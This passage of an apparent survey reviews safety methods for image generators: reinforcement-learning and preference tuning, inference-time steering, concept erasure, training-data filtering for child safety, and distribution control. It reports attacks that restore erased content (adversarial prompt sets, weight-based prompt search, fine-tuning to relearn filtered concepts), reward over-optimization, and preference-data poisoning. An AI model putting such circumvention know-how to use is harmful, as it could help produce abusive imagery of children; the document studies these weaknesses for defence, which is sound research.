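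Another approach is to judge the finished images instead of specifying each prediction the model should make while generating them. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) does this for flow-matching models by treating concept erasure as reward optimization.

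## The case for tuning: rewarding safe images

Concept erasure requires a name for what it removes, and some unsafe pictures don't have one. *AlignGuard* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows how much safety depends on context by comparing a harmless kitchen scene that includes knives with a scene of someone harassing another person with a knife. Erasing "knife" would affect both scenes.

Reward optimization scores the whole picture, and one score can cover several kinds of harm, so the developer doesn't need a separate edit for each. If the model keeps generating new pictures during training, the score can also catch unsafe content that a fixed set of examples would miss.

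Many developers already tune their models on human preferences, a stage of training where a safety score would fit. *The Alignment Illusion* (Duan, Yao and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 14 popular image models released since mid-2023. It found no developer who reported this tuning before May 2025, but every model with a public technical report since August 2025 had gone through it.

### Denoising as a series of decisions

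Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding outcomes instead of showing it correct answers. With image generators, the reward arrives only once, after about fifty denoising steps, and training must use it to adjust every step. *Denoising diffusion policy optimization*, or DDPO, does this by treating each step as a decision. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) introduced the method, and *Understanding Sampler Stochasticity in Training Diffusion Models for RLHF* (2025) defines its parts as follows. At noise level t, the model has a prompt c and an unfinished picture x_t. Its decision is the next, slightly cleaner picture x_{t−1}. The reward r(x₀, c) depends only on the final picture x₀ and the prompt.

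Each decision is partly random. The network's prediction gives a central value μ, and the program picks the next picture from a bell curve around it. This makes it easy to calculate how probable each step was:

log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) = −‖x_{t−1} − μ_θ(x_t, c)‖² / 2σ_t² + constant

where σ_t is the width of the curve. Adjusting the weights θ moves μ, and a step becomes more probable when μ moves towards it. DDPO changes the weights in the direction

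∇J = E[ Σ_t r(x₀, c) · ∇ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

Here J is the average reward, and ∇ is the direction of change that raises a quantity fastest. The program draws a picture, scores it, and makes every step that led to it more probable in proportion to the score. A picture that scores 0.9 gets three times the weight of one that scores 0.3, so over many pictures the steps that lead to higher scores become more probable than the others. The formula uses only the score itself, so the score can come from almost anything, including a person.

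The simplest form of DDPO can use each batch of images for only one update, because its formula holds only for images generated with the current weights. Another version can reuse a batch for several updates because it corrects for how much more or less probable each denoising step has become under the new weights.

### Learning from pairs of images

The standard way to train on human preferences is to show people pairs of outputs, train a reward model to predict their choices, and use reinforcement learning to raise the predicted reward. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes the reinforcement learning stage as unstable and compute-intensive because every update needs new samples. Direct preference optimization (DPO) reaches the same goal without a separate reward model.

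DPO starts from a compromise. The developer wants a high reward but also wants the model to stay close to the original, p_ref. If β is the strength of the penalty for moving away, the best model is

p*(x|c) ∝ p_ref(x|c) · exp(r(x, c) / β)

Solving for a picture's reward gives β log(p*/p_ref) plus a term that depends only on the prompt. That term cancels when both pictures in a pair come from the same prompt, so training can use the pairs directly, with the model's own probabilities in place of a reward.

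A diffusion model cannot easily calculate the probability of a whole picture, so Diffusion-DPO uses its denoising error, which is usually low for pictures the model finds likely. For a preferred picture x⁺ and a rejected picture x⁻, the loss is

−log sigmoid(−β[(L(x⁺) − L_ref(x⁺)) − (L(x⁻) − L_ref(x⁻))])

L is the error of the model being trained, L_ref is the error of a frozen copy, and the sigmoid function maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is 0, the sigmoid is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose β is 20 and training lowers the error on a safe picture by 0.02 and raises it on an unsafe one by 0.03. The bracket is then −0.05, the sigmoid is 0.73 and the loss falls to 0.31. The loss depends only on the difference between the two changes in error, so it would also fall if the error rose on both pictures but rose more on the unsafe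 one.

AlignGuard, originally called SafetyDPO, applies this to safety without human raters. Liu and colleagues had a language model write prompts for 723 unsafe concepts in the same seven categories as I2P, then rewrite each prompt to remove only the unsafe part. The image model generated an image from each version, and the team trained it on 15,690 of the resulting pairs. For an unsafe prompt, the preferred image is the safe one, so the tuned model responds to a request for a violent scene with a similar scene without violence. A second term in the loss trains the model on the safe prompts so that it keeps following them.

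The team also tried making a black image the preferred response, to imitate the way chatbots refuse requests. That left 21% of pictures inappropriate, compared with 7% when the paired safe images were preferred, and did more damage to image quality. This fits the finding by Bui and colleagues that the best replacement for an erased concept is a closely related one.

Training a separate LoRA adapter for each of the seven categories and then merging them worked better than training one adapter for all seven. The team built the merged adapter piece by piece, taking each piece from the adapter where it responded most strongly on the largest number of unsafe prompts. The merged adapter left 4% to 9% of pictures inappropriate, depending on the category, compared with 16% to 22% for the single adapter.

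On I2P, AlignGuard cut the share of inappropriate images from Stable Diffusion 1.5 from 36% to 11%. Safe Latent Diffusion cut it to 19%, ESD-u to 25% and UCE to 30%. Image quality hardly changed under AlignGuard, as FID rose from 69.8 to 71.0. On the larger model SDXL, AlignGuard cut the share from 31% to 8%, but FID worsened more, from 68.9 to 75.2.

AlignGuard leads partly because it had more training data. The other methods broke down when the team gave them all 723 concepts, so the team gave them only the seven category names, while AlignGuard trained on thousands of prompts and images. Still, being able to use that much data is an advantage for a developer who wants to cover many harms at once.

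### Comparing images in a group

DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs. *Group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), which began as a method for language models, has the model draw new pictures throughout training. It draws several for the same prompt and scores each against the others. The advantage of picture k is

A_k = (r_k − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose four pictures get rewards of 0.30, 0.25, 0.20 and 0.25. The mean is 0.25, so the differences from it are 0.05, 0, −0.05 and 0. Their squares average 0.00125, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.035. Dividing each difference by the standard deviation gives advantages of about 1.41, 0, −1.41 and 0. The update makes the denoising steps behind the 0.30 picture more probable and those behind the 0.20 picture less probable, while the other two pictures have no effect.

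GRPO also limits how far one batch can move the model. For each denoising step, it maximizes

min(ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A)

where ρ is the step's probability under the new weights divided by its probability under the old ones, and the clip function keeps ρ within a set range. With ε = 0.1, a step in the 0.30 picture can add at most 1.1 × 1.41, or about 1.56. Once the step is 10% more probable than before, making it still more probable gains nothing.

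Kumar, Deria and colleagues (2026) explain in *SafeDiffusion-R1* why comparing pictures within a group helps with safety. In their training, harmless prompts typically received rewards of 0.25 to 0.30, while explicit pictures received less than 0.08. Without the comparison, unsafe prompts would dominate the updates and the model would overcorrect. GRPO removes the difference in scale, so rewards of 0.030, 0.025, 0.020 and 0.025 would give the same advantages as rewards ten times as large.

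This also discards information. If all four pictures are explicit, the least explicit one still gets a positive advantage. If all four are safe, GRPO magnifies any small differences in their scores.

### SafeDiffusion-R1

Reward models for images usually measure how well a picture matches its prompt and how much people would like it, so they reward unsafe pictures when the prompt is unsafe. SafeDiffusion-R1 scores the picture against an altered description instead, while the generator still receives the original prompt.

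The method uses a version of CLIP trained on human preferences. CLIP turns both texts and pictures into vectors, and a picture's vector points in nearly the same direction as that of a text that describes it well. Kumar and colleagues took five phrases for safe images, such as "appropriate image", and three for sexual content. They averaged the vectors in each group and subtracted one average from the other:

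v_safe = (z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe) / ‖z̄_safe − z̄_unsafe‖

This *safety direction* stays fixed during training. If a prompt's vector z_T points away from it, meaning that z_T · v_safe is negative, the program shifts the vector before calculating the reward:

z′_T = (z_T + α v_safe) / ‖z_T + α v_safe‖

reward = z_I · z′_T

Here z_I is the picture's vector and α sets the size of the shift. For other prompts, the reward is the ordinary z_I · z_T.

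In a two-dimensional example, let the safety direction be (0, 1) and an unsafe prompt be (0.8, −0.6). A picture that matches the prompt exactly has the same vector and would normally get a reward of 1. A picture of the same subject with nothing unsafe in it might be (1, 0) and would get 0.8. With α = 0.5, the shifted prompt is about (0.99, −0.12). The unsafe picture now gets 0.87 and the safe one 0.99, so GRPO reinforces the safe one.

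The team tuned Stable Diffusion 1.4 on about 1,900 prompts for nudity and more than 7,100 harmless ones that specified numbers, colours and arrangements of objects. They also trained a version with only the unsafe phrases as anchors. The table gives results on I2P.

| | Original model | Main version | Unsafe-anchor version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inappropriate images | 48.9% | 18.07% | 33.43% |
| Nudity detections | 646 | 31 | 15 |
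| Nudity detections without feet, bellies and armpits | 304 | 4 | 3 |

The paper's abstract reports 18.07% and 15 detections together, but the two figures come from different versions. Detections of feet, bellies and armpits account for almost all of the difference between 31 and 15, so the main version is better.

The main version also produced fewer inappropriate images in categories that were not the focus of its training. The share of inappropriate images fell from 46.3% to 17.33% for violence prompts and from 47.9% to 15.86% for self-harm. It fell less for harassment (37.5% to 25.12%) and illegal activity (40.0% to 26.00%), where the harm often has little to do with how a picture looks.

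The evidence on ordinary use is mixed. GenEval, a test of whether pictures contain the right objects in the right colours and places, rose from 42.08% to 47.83%. Much of the gain probably comes from the harmless training prompts, which closely resemble the test. A version trained only on nudity prompts reached 44.12%, which suggests that the safety tuning itself did not lower the score. FID worsened from 37.35 to 52.28, compared with 37.41 for UCE. Kumar and colleagues attribute this to training on generated pictures, which differ from the photographs that FID uses as its reference. They may be right, and their sample pictures look good, but viewers' ratings would be better evidence.

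SafeDiffusion-R1 does not settle whether generating new images during training works better than learning from fixed pairs. Kumar and colleagues list AlignGuard at 19.82% inappropriate images, close to their own method's 18.07%, but at 425 nudity detections. That nudity figure comes from Stable Diffusion 2.1, a different starting model. The 19.82% is also odd because all five category rates listed with it are higher, though two categories are missing. A fair test would tune the same model both ways on the same prompts.

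### Steering a frozen generator

In *Safe Image Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, Han and Lee (2026) use rewards to train a small separate network, called a policy, that steers the generator as it produces an image. The generator itself doesn't change, so their method is a form of inference-time guidance.

Every few steps, the program estimates the final picture from the unfinished one, and a small detector scores the estimate for unsafe content. The policy then gives a number a between 0 and 1, and the program adjusts the noise prediction:

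ε̃ = ε_base − κ · a · d

ε_base is the usual prediction with classifier-free guidance, κ is a fixed scale and d is the unsafe direction. The direction includes only the parts of the latent where the user's prompt and a written unsafe concept push the same way. If a is 0, the picture continues as normal. Safe Latent Diffusion calculates its correction with a fixed rule, while Han and Lee's policy learns when to step in and how strongly.

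DDPO gives every step in generating a picture the same credit, even if only a few of them made it unsafe. Han and Lee add a reward at each intervention, based on how much the unsafe score has just fallen, minus penalties for strong interventions and for changing the picture a lot. A final reward covers safety, visual appeal and the match to the prompt. When they removed the per-intervention rewards, the share of inappropriate images from adversarial prompts rose from 17% to 29%.

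The full method cut Stable Diffusion 1.5's rate of inappropriate images from 41% to 21% on ordinary prompts and from 49% to 17% on adversarial ones. SAFREE, which steers generation without training, reached 21% and 20%, so the learned policy had little advantage over it on ordinary prompts. On Stable Diffusion 3, the full method cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 19%.

As with other guidance, anyone who holds the weights can leave the policy out. Han and Lee also tested an attacker who tampers with the image while the model is generating it. Depending on how late the tampering came, the unprotected model produced inappropriate images 60% to 72% of the time, and the protected one 28% to 48%. But someone who can tamper this way usually controls the program and could run it without the policy, so the method makes most sense for a hosted service.

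### When the score is wrong

Liang, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Integrating Reinforcement Learning with Visual Generative Models*, argue that in this kind of training the choice of algorithm matters less than the reward model. If the reward model cannot recognize a harm, training does not reward the image model for avoiding it. Han and Lee acknowledge that their own detector has this limit, since it learned from two existing detectors and may miss whatever those miss. To check, they rescored their images with Q16, a classifier they had not used in training. Q16 flagged 20% of the images that Stable Diffusion 1.5 made from ordinary prompts, down from 43% without the policy, so the improvement does not depend on the training detectors.

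Q16 is a weaker check on SafeDiffusion-R1 because it is built on CLIP and may make the same errors as the CLIP-based reward. NudeNet works differently, so the paper's nudity results are more trustworthy.

Even a reward model that recognizes harm can lead to reward over-optimization, in which the score keeps improving while the pictures get worse. Kumar and colleagues saw this with a simpler reward that only penalized pictures for matching unsafe prompts. On nudity prompts, the average unsafe score fell from 0.99 to 0.018, but FID rose from 91 to 167 and the pictures became blurred and lost their structure. Such pictures still scored well because they didn't match any unsafe prompt. The steered reward lowered the unsafe score further, to 0.002, with an FID of 98.5, because it also rewarded safe images.

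The usual protection is a penalty for moving too far from the original model. Liang and colleagues describe such a penalty for every main method, including DPO and GRPO. The developer has to set its strength carefully, because a strong penalty also keeps the model closer to the original, which produces unsafe images.

The preference data is another weak point. Duan and colleagues showed that someone who contributes corrupted examples to it can make the tuned model produce content they choose.

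Kusumba, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *EraseFlow*, avoid the reward model altogether. An earlier version of their method, which scored pictures with a classifier, became unstable and eventually ruined the model's general output. EraseFlow instead gives a fixed reward R to any path that the model takes when drawing a safe anchor, such as "fully dressed". It then tunes the model to follow that path when the prompt is the unwanted concept c, by reducing the squared difference between the two sides of

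log Z + Σ_t log p_θ(x*_{t−1} | x*_t, c) = log R + Σ_t log q(x*_t | x*_{t−1})

The images x* are the stages of a path generated for the anchor, q is the probability of stepping back along that path by adding noise, and Z is a single number also learned during training. EraseFlow has the same aim as concept ablation, but it matches the probability of the whole path instead of separate noise predictions.

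The team proves that if the two sides match perfectly, the prompt "nudity" produces exactly the same range of pictures as "fully dressed". They conclude that this completely erases the concept. But the proof covers only the prompt used in tuning, so other words might still produce nudity.

EraseFlow took under three minutes to train. Compared with a version that added a reward model to the same path-matching method, it produced nudity slightly more often on ordinary I2P prompts (2.8% against 2.1%) and less often on two sets of adversarial prompts (0% against 2.5%, and 0.6% against 1.7%). The first two differences amount to only one or two pictures each, but the last is about 11 in 1,000. Dropping the reward model therefore did not clearly make the erasure worse.

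AlignGuard and SafeDiffusion-R1 have the model generate unsafe images during training, which would be a crime if the images were CSAM. Another benefit of EraseFlow is that it avoids this problem, as UCE's calculation does, because its training generates only images of the safe anchor.

### Adversarial prompts and further training

Kusumba and colleagues tested how well several tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4 resist attempts to bring nudity back. One version was tuned with DUO, a method that uses preference pairs to erase a concept. The table gives the share of prompts that produced nudity.

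| Model | Ordinary I2P prompts | Ring-A-Bell prompts | MMA-Diffusion prompts | Search using the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 93.7% | 59.5% | 55.2% | 100% |
| ESD | 13.3% | 13.9% | 11.0% | 78.8% |
| DUO | 16.9% | 20.3% | 35.9% | 64.4% |
| EraseFlow | 2.8% | 0% | 0.6% | 33.9% |

Ring-A-Bell and MMA-Diffusion are collections of adversarial prompts that need no access to the tuned model's weights. For the last column, the attacker had the weights and used them to search for prompts that work. (The I2P prompts are a selection of 142 that nearly always produce nudity in the original model.)

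DUO did worse than ESD on both collections but better against the search that used the model's weights, so training on preferences did not make the model consistently harder to attack than ordinary erasure did. EraseFlow did much better than either, but an attacker with the weights still succeeded about a third of the time. A model can therefore score almost perfectly on ordinary prompts and still be able to produce unsafe images.

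Combining EraseFlow with AdvUnlearn, the adversarial training method from *Defensive Unlearning*, reduced the last figure to 1.4%. This took about a day of training and worsened FID from 18.9 to 22.2. AdvUnlearn trains against the type of attack used in the test, so a different attack might succeed more often.

AlignGuard's results look stronger than DUO's. Liu and colleagues used four published methods to create adversarial prompts from their own test set. Depending on the method, the original model produced inappropriate images 43% to 67% of the time, ESD-u 21% to 43%, and AlignGuard 7% to 12%. But the main text does not specify whether the search for prompts targeted the original model or the tuned one. If it targeted the original, the test shows only that those prompts carry over poorly to AlignGuard, and a search aimed at AlignGuard could find others that work. Han and Lee also made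 their adversarial prompts with published methods and do not describe adapting them to the policy, so the same uncertainty applies to their results.

Kumar and colleagues report no test of SafeDiffusion-R1 against adversarial prompts. This is a significant gap because the method has some of the best results on ordinary prompts.

There is even less evidence about further training. Liu and colleagues suggest that merging AlignGuard's adapter into the model's weights makes the safety tuning difficult to reverse. Merging leaves no separate file to delete, but their main experiments, like those in *EraseFlow* and *SafeDiffusion-R1*, do not test whether the tuning survives later fine-tuning.

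## The case for filtering the training data

Data filtering removes images or captions from the training set before training starts, whereas tuning tries to remove something a model has already learned. Supporters of filtering argue that a model should never learn to draw prohibited content, because an adversarial prompt cannot bring back an ability the model never had. Creţu and colleagues note that other researchers have called filtering the "gold standard" for disabling unwanted abilities.

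The main statement of this view for child safety is Thorn and All Tech Is Human's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024). Thorn builds technology to protect children from sexual abuse, and All Tech Is Human is a non-profit that promotes responsible technology. They began the work in July 2023 with a group of AI companies, according to their comment to the US standards agency NIST, *Reducing the Risk of Synthetic Content*.

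The two groups ask developers to find and remove CSAM in their training data. Because a model can combine lawful pictures of children with lawful pornography, they also ask developers of open models to do their best to keep children out of any dataset that contains adult sexual content. They expect this separation to have a "significant" effect, making a model harder to misuse directly or after fine-tuning. They accept that overly strict filtering could make a model worse at harmless tasks.

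### What the companies promised

*All Tech Is Human Partners with Thorn and Leading Tech Companies* (Polgar, 2024) lists ten companies that had joined by April 23, 2024: Amazon, Anthropic, Civitai, Google, Meta, Metaphysic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and Stability AI. According to Thorn, half of them had helped write the guidance.

The shared pledge is looser than the guidance. Signatories promise to remove CSAM from their training data and to address the risk of including depictions of children alongside adult sexual content, but they don't promise to separate the two. Stability AI does promise to separate them in its *Generative AI Principles to Prevent Child Sexual Abuse*. Meta (2024) signed with the qualifier that the principles were "to be applied as appropriate".

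*Safety by Design* (Portnoff and Simpson, 2025) collects the companies' own accounts of the first year, which Thorn did not verify. Google and Meta reported filtering out CSAM, and Google said it had found some in 2025 and reported it to the authorities' clearing house. Mistral AI reported removing all nudity from its image data, but it offers no image generator of its own. Neither Google's nor Meta's entry mentions separating depictions of children from lawful sexual content. Metaphysic, which makes AI video for film studios, reported doing so. It said its detector for sexual content was around 95% accurate and its tools for estimating age generally performed worse.

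The companies evidently accept that training data matters, but it is much less clear how many of them do what Thorn and All Tech Is Human asked for.

### Two early filters

OpenAI trained a version of GLIDE, an early image generator, on data from which it had filtered all images of people. None of the prompts its developers tried produced a picture of a person, harmful or benign. Creţu and colleagues take this as a sign that removing people is enough to stop direct misuse, but the filter also makes the model far less general than any commercial one.

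Stable Diffusion 2's developers filtered more narrowly, removing images with high NSFW scores from LAION but keeping ordinary pictures of people. The model could still produce explicit images. In Gandikota and colleagues' I2P test, it produced about half as many images with exposed body parts as Stable Diffusion 1.4, a smaller drop than ESD achieved.

Erasure researchers often argue from results like this. Pham and colleagues, citing the ESD paper, write that unsafe concepts often persist despite filtering. *Weeding Out Bad Seeds* (2026) calls filtering "fundamentally flawed" because it often discards huge amounts of data and still misses the material it targets.

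The Stable Diffusion figures only weakly support such a general claim. Version 2 also has a different text encoder and a higher resolution, so the filter was not the only change. The figures do not show whether a stricter filter would have worked better, either. Measuring the effect of filtering alone requires two models that differ only in their training data.

### A game between attacker and developer

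Creţu and colleagues tested the child-safety proposal by training such models, in a study accepted for the 2026 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. They filtered out images of children because "child" is easier to define than "sexually explicit conduct". Their definition covers anyone under 18 in a photograph or drawing, even if only part of the body is visible.

They measure protection with a game. The attacker has a method T for altering the model M, which may be to leave it alone, and a strategy for choosing prompts and starting noise. One round goes as follows:

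1. The attacker alters the model, giving M′ = T(M).
2. The attacker's strategy supplies a prompt p and starting noise z.
3. The altered model produces a picture, x = M′(p, z).
4. A judge labels the picture, and the attacker wins if it shows what they wanted.

An attacker with black-box access usually has to skip the first step and accept random noise. The label can also include other traits the attacker cares about, such as whether the picture looks like a photograph or resembles a particular person.

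Ideally no attacker could ever win, but nobody can prove that about a model or try every prompt. The team therefore asks whether winning would take too long:

t₁ + t₂ × Q ≥ t_max

Here t₁ is the time needed to alter the model, t₂ is the time needed to make and judge one picture, and t_max is a period the developer chooses, such as 20 years. Q is the number of tries, or queries, that give the attacker a 95% chance of at least one success. With r again the chance that one try succeeds, Q is the smallest n for which

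1 − (1 − r)ⁿ ≥ 0.95

Suppose r is 0.3. After eight tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94.2%, which is just below the threshold. After nine it is 96.0%, so Q = 9.

When r is small, Q is about 3/r. If a safeguard cuts the success rate to 0.3%, an attacker has to generate about 1,000 pictures, and a graphics processor can make each one in seconds. Protecting a hosted model this way therefore requires an extremely low success rate. For an open model, the developer also needs t₁ to be large, ideally close to the time it takes to train a model from scratch.

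### Finding the children

Before training anything, Creţu and colleagues tested more than 20 automatic ways of detecting children. Some estimated ages from faces or bodies, some asked a vision-language model a yes-or-no question about the picture, and others searched the caption for words such as "toddler" or had a language model read it.

The team used two datasets. CC3M has about 2.3 million web images with carefully cleaned captions, and LAION-Face has 34.3 million images with faces and rougher captions. For each kind of information, the table shows the detector that found the most children in hand-labelled samples.

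| Information used | CC3M: children found | CC3M: false alarms | LAION-Face: children found | LAION-Face: false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caption | 58.8% | 5.9% | 67.5% | 7.0% |
| Image | 87.9% | 10.9% | 86.1% | 7.1% |
| Both | 93.9% | 35.0% | 92.4% | 13.3% |

About 7% of the images in CC3M show children. If the same is true of the 2.32 billion English image-text pairs in LAION-5B, the best detector, which finds 94% of images of children, would miss roughly 10 million of them.

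Filtering would also remove many harmless pictures. The filter took out 27.2% of CC3M, and by these figures about three in four of the removed pictures had no child in them. Some of the errors came from crude word matching, which can find "brat" in "celebration".

Cost is another obstacle. By the team's estimate, running the best detector on all of LAION-Face would have taken 11,920 days of processing and cost $23,400, so they used a cheaper one that found 87.3% of the children. That left about 519,000 pictures of children in LAION-Face, compared with at least 9,800 in CC3M.

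Better detectors may exist. The team mentions a concurrent study that reported a 99% detection rate, but that study did not count drawings of children and measured detection only on easier cases, pictures whose captions contained words like "children" or "family".

### What the filtered models could still draw

Creţu and colleagues used a child wearing glasses as a lawful proxy for CSAM, with the glasses standing in for sexual conduct. Like nudity, glasses can change how recognizable a person is. The filter tries to remove children from the training data but leaves glasses in.

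The team trained Stable Diffusion's denoising network from scratch on each dataset, once with the filter and once without. Each pair started with the same weights and received its data in the same order. Human raters judged the pictures on a seven-point scale, and a picture counted as a success if the rater was at least slightly confident that it showed a child wearing glasses.

| Attack on the filtered model | Access | Tries needed: CC3M | Tries needed: LAION-Face | Added apparent age: CC3M | Added apparent age: LAION-Face |
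|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompts | Black-box | 12 | 9 | 7.9 years | 7.3 years |
| Automated prompt search | Black-box | 9 | 7 | 6.5 years | 6.6 years |
| Handwritten prompts after fine-tuning | White-box | 1 more than unfiltered | Same as unfiltered | 2.6 years | 3.3 years |

Twelve tries correspond to the filtered model producing the forbidden combination in 22% to 24% of pictures. The figures for automated search slightly understate how hard that attack was, because they count only the final picture from each search, not the ones the program generated along the way. The handwritten prompts did not require these extra pictures.

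Filtering made raters much less confident that the models' pictures showed a child wearing glasses, by 2.4 points on CC3M and 2.1 on LAION-Face. Among the pictures that still counted as successes, the average estimated age rose from about 7.5 to about 15. A 15-year-old is a minor, so filtering still failed, but some of these pictures were probably borderline because the average was so close to 18.

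Most of the effect of filtering disappeared when the attacker had the weights. After fine-tuning on ordinary pictures of children, the gap in raters' confidence shrank to 0.9 points on CC3M and 0.4 on LAION-Face, and the number of tries returned almost to the unfiltered model's level.

The team found no significant effect of filtering on personalization. Raters were about as confident that the pictures showed a child wearing glasses, and that they showed the right child, whether or not the original data had been filtered. The test could have missed a modest difference, because it used only three children, ten pictures of each per model and five in-house raters. The result is still important because offenders use personalization to make images of real children.

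### When the filter misses nothing

A supporter of filtering could blame these results on the 6% to 13% of children that the detectors missed. Creţu and colleagues therefore chose Sprigatito, a cat-like Pokémon character released in November 2022, after Stable Diffusion 1.4 was trained. The model's training data could not have included the character, which is equivalent to filtering it out perfectly.

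Prompting the model with Sprigatito's name or with 20 written descriptions of the character never produced a recognizable image of it. After the team fine-tuned the model on pictures of the character, 87 of 100 images showed it wearing glasses. The name contains "gatito", Spanish for "kitten", which might have helped, so the team also tried a scrambled version. The scrambled name worked in 85 of 100 images when the fine-tuning included the text encoder.

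Removal aims to leave a model unable to draw something unless it learns it again. Stable Diffusion 1.4 was already in that position with Sprigatito, and it needed little fine-tuning to learn the character. For an open model, then, even true removal offers little protection unless relearning is also hard. It may be harder for other subjects. Sprigatito is a cartoon cat, which is easy to learn for a model trained on many cats and cartoons, but a model that had never been trained on images of people might need far more fine-tuning before it could draw a person.

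### Playgrounds and mothers

Filtering out pictures of children also removes the other things in those pictures. Creţu and colleagues used their models to generate 50 pictures of each of three related subjects, "woman", "mother" and "playground".

The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was worse at generating playgrounds, probably because every picture in that dataset contains a face and the faces at playgrounds are mostly children's. Filtering CC3M, which has many pictures without people, made no difference to playgrounds. Mothers became slightly easier to generate, perhaps because fewer of the remaining pictures also had a child in them, but they looked older. On LAION-Face, women and mothers also appeared more often as paintings or other artwork.

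The team then tried filters with fewer false alarms. On LAION-Face, these stopped mothers from looking older and women from appearing more often as artwork. On CC3M, however, they led to fewer playgrounds and more stylized mothers than using no filter, so the damage did not come only from removing the wrong pictures. The standard measure of image quality changed significantly in only two comparisons, so a developer who checked only that score would probably have missed these effects.

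Larger datasets should help, since more images of playgrounds would remain after filtering. But they would not fix the bias if the filter removed images of some kinds of mothers more often than others.

### How far the results reach

The models in this study were small by industry standards and worked at low resolution. Creţu and colleagues argue that this makes their results conservative, because a filter misses more images of children in a larger dataset and a stronger model is better at combining concepts. They note that attackers needed fewer tries with LAION-Face than with the smaller CC3M. But the filter also missed twice the share of images of children in LAION-Face, 12.7% compared with 6.1%, so dataset size may not be the reason.

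The proxy is a bigger source of uncertainty. Some of the children that the filter missed were probably already wearing glasses, in which case the model did not have to combine anything. The test pictures also showed faces and clothed people, while CSAM may show neither. Combining children with sexual content could be harder or easier for a model than adding glasses.

The team tested only the Stable Diffusion 1 design, which they chose because offenders favour it, though they expect similar results from later versions. They also kept the existing text encoder, which was trained on unfiltered data. They tested only one way of following Thorn and All Tech Is Human's advice. A developer could instead keep images of children and remove sexual content, as Stable Diffusion 2's developers tried to do.

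These limits do little to weaken the evidence against filtering as a defence for open models, because the fine-tuning results agree across both datasets and the Sprigatito test used a full-sized model.

Thorn's *Safety by Design* (2025), an October progress update, predates the study but raises several of the same points. Thorn warns that general NSFW filters can miss CSAM, and that more companies need a plan for models that combine children with adult sexual content. It wants companies to apply the same safeguards to open models as to closed ones, and to invest in protections for open models that can withstand later tampering. Thorn and All Tech Is Human had also presented their measures as part of a layered response, in which no single step has to succeed alone.

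That is a reasonable defence of filtering on a hosted service, because every extra try gives the company's other safeguards another chance to catch the user, although Creţu and colleagues point out that a determined offender can spread the attempts over several accounts. The defence is weaker for open models, which the original recommendation was about, because the study found that fine-tuning them undid nearly all the protection.

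Thorn and All Tech Is Human also want CSAM removed from training data to stop models from reproducing pictures of real victims and from producing abusive images in response to innocent prompts. The glasses experiment did not test either benefit, so the case for removing CSAM does not depend on its results.

### Filtering against erasure

In *Pristine Models* (October 2026), Rajan, Singh and colleagues tested filtering and erasure on the same task. They used ImageNet, a collection of about a million photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. They treated the 131 classes of dogs and their relatives as safe and the other 869 as forbidden. The team trained one Stable Diffusion model on all the classes and another on only the safe ones. They then applied several safeguards to the first model and used an image classifier to check what each version generated.

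| Model | Safe class drawn correctly | Forbidden class drawn when requested |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on everything | 82% | 67% |
| Trained on safe classes only | 80% | 2% |
| UCE | 79% | 7% |
| SPEED | 82% | 24% |
| SAFREE | 73% | 28% |
| ScaPre | 66% | 30% |

UCE, SPEED and ScaPre edit the weights, while SAFREE steers the model during generation. Filtering left the fewest forbidden pictures and came close to the unfiltered model on the safe classes. It reduced image quality, raising FID from 7.92 to 10.72, but UCE raised it more, to 12.43. When prompts described a forbidden object without naming it, the filtered model drew the object 2.8% of the time, compared with 32.3% for the unfiltered model.

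The experiment favours filtering. ImageNet's labels make it easy to remove every forbidden picture, which Creţu and colleagues could not do with web data. Erasing 869 of 1,000 classes is also a much larger task than erasing nudity, and methods that edit weights tend to do more damage as they erase more concepts. The result is good evidence that training on clean data works better than mass erasure against ordinary prompts, but it is little evidence about removing a single concept when the data is messy.

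In the same paper, Rajan and colleagues also tested filtering on messier data, using CC12M, a dataset of about 12 million captioned web images. They had a vision-language model label 11 restricted categories, including weapons and children, which made up 38% of the dataset. An image model trained without filtering drew the restricted concept in 56% of requests for one, compared with 5.9%, or about one in 17, for a model trained with filtering. By the formula above, an attacker would need about 50 tries at that lower rate. Filtering also reduced the score on one test of how well pictures follow their prompts, from 84.2 to 79.3.

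The team's own method tries to avoid that loss by training on all the data while keeping the restricted knowledge in a separate part of the network. Each attention layer has a shared branch and a branch for unsafe material. The ImageNet version adds a third branch for safe material. A language model splits each caption between the branches, and the developer removes the unsafe branch after training.

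In a toy version with handwritten digits, the team treated 0 to 4 as safe and 5 to 9 as unsafe, and only the unsafe digits appeared in thick strokes. The shared branch learned about thickness, and the unsafe branch learned the shapes of 5 to 9. Without the unsafe branch, the model could draw a thick 3, which never appeared in training, but it could not draw a 7.

On ImageNet, this method produced almost no forbidden classes and had an FID of 8.35, much closer to the unfiltered model's. On CC12M, it followed prompts better than plain filtering, scoring 82.3, but drew restricted concepts in 13.3% of requests, more than twice as often. Adding the branches to a finished model and retraining it on all the original data separated the unsafe material less cleanly than including the branches from the start.

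Rajan and colleagues present their method as a complement to erasure, which developers would still need for anything they decide to restrict later. The method cannot replace the removal of CSAM from the training data, because nobody may lawfully train on such images in any branch. Their main experiments do not include adversarial prompts or fine-tuning. For an open model, the lack of fine-tuning tests is more worrying, because the shared part of the network has also learned from the restricted pictures and might relearn the missing concepts faster than a model never trained on those pictures.

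## The case for controlling how models are distributed

Tuning and filtering both produce a safer model, but neither method makes people switch to it. A company that runs its own image service can replace the model overnight for every user. If a company has published the weights, it can release a safer version but cannot recall the original. People who have the original can keep it, copy it, train it further and run it without its safety checker.

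Completely removing a concept from a model that is already public would help people who use the new copy, such as someone who would otherwise get an unwanted nude picture from an innocent prompt, or a company that builds a product on the model. But someone who wants the concept and still has the original could keep using it. Neither better erasure nor filtering would change this, so people who hold the third view focus on who can get which files.

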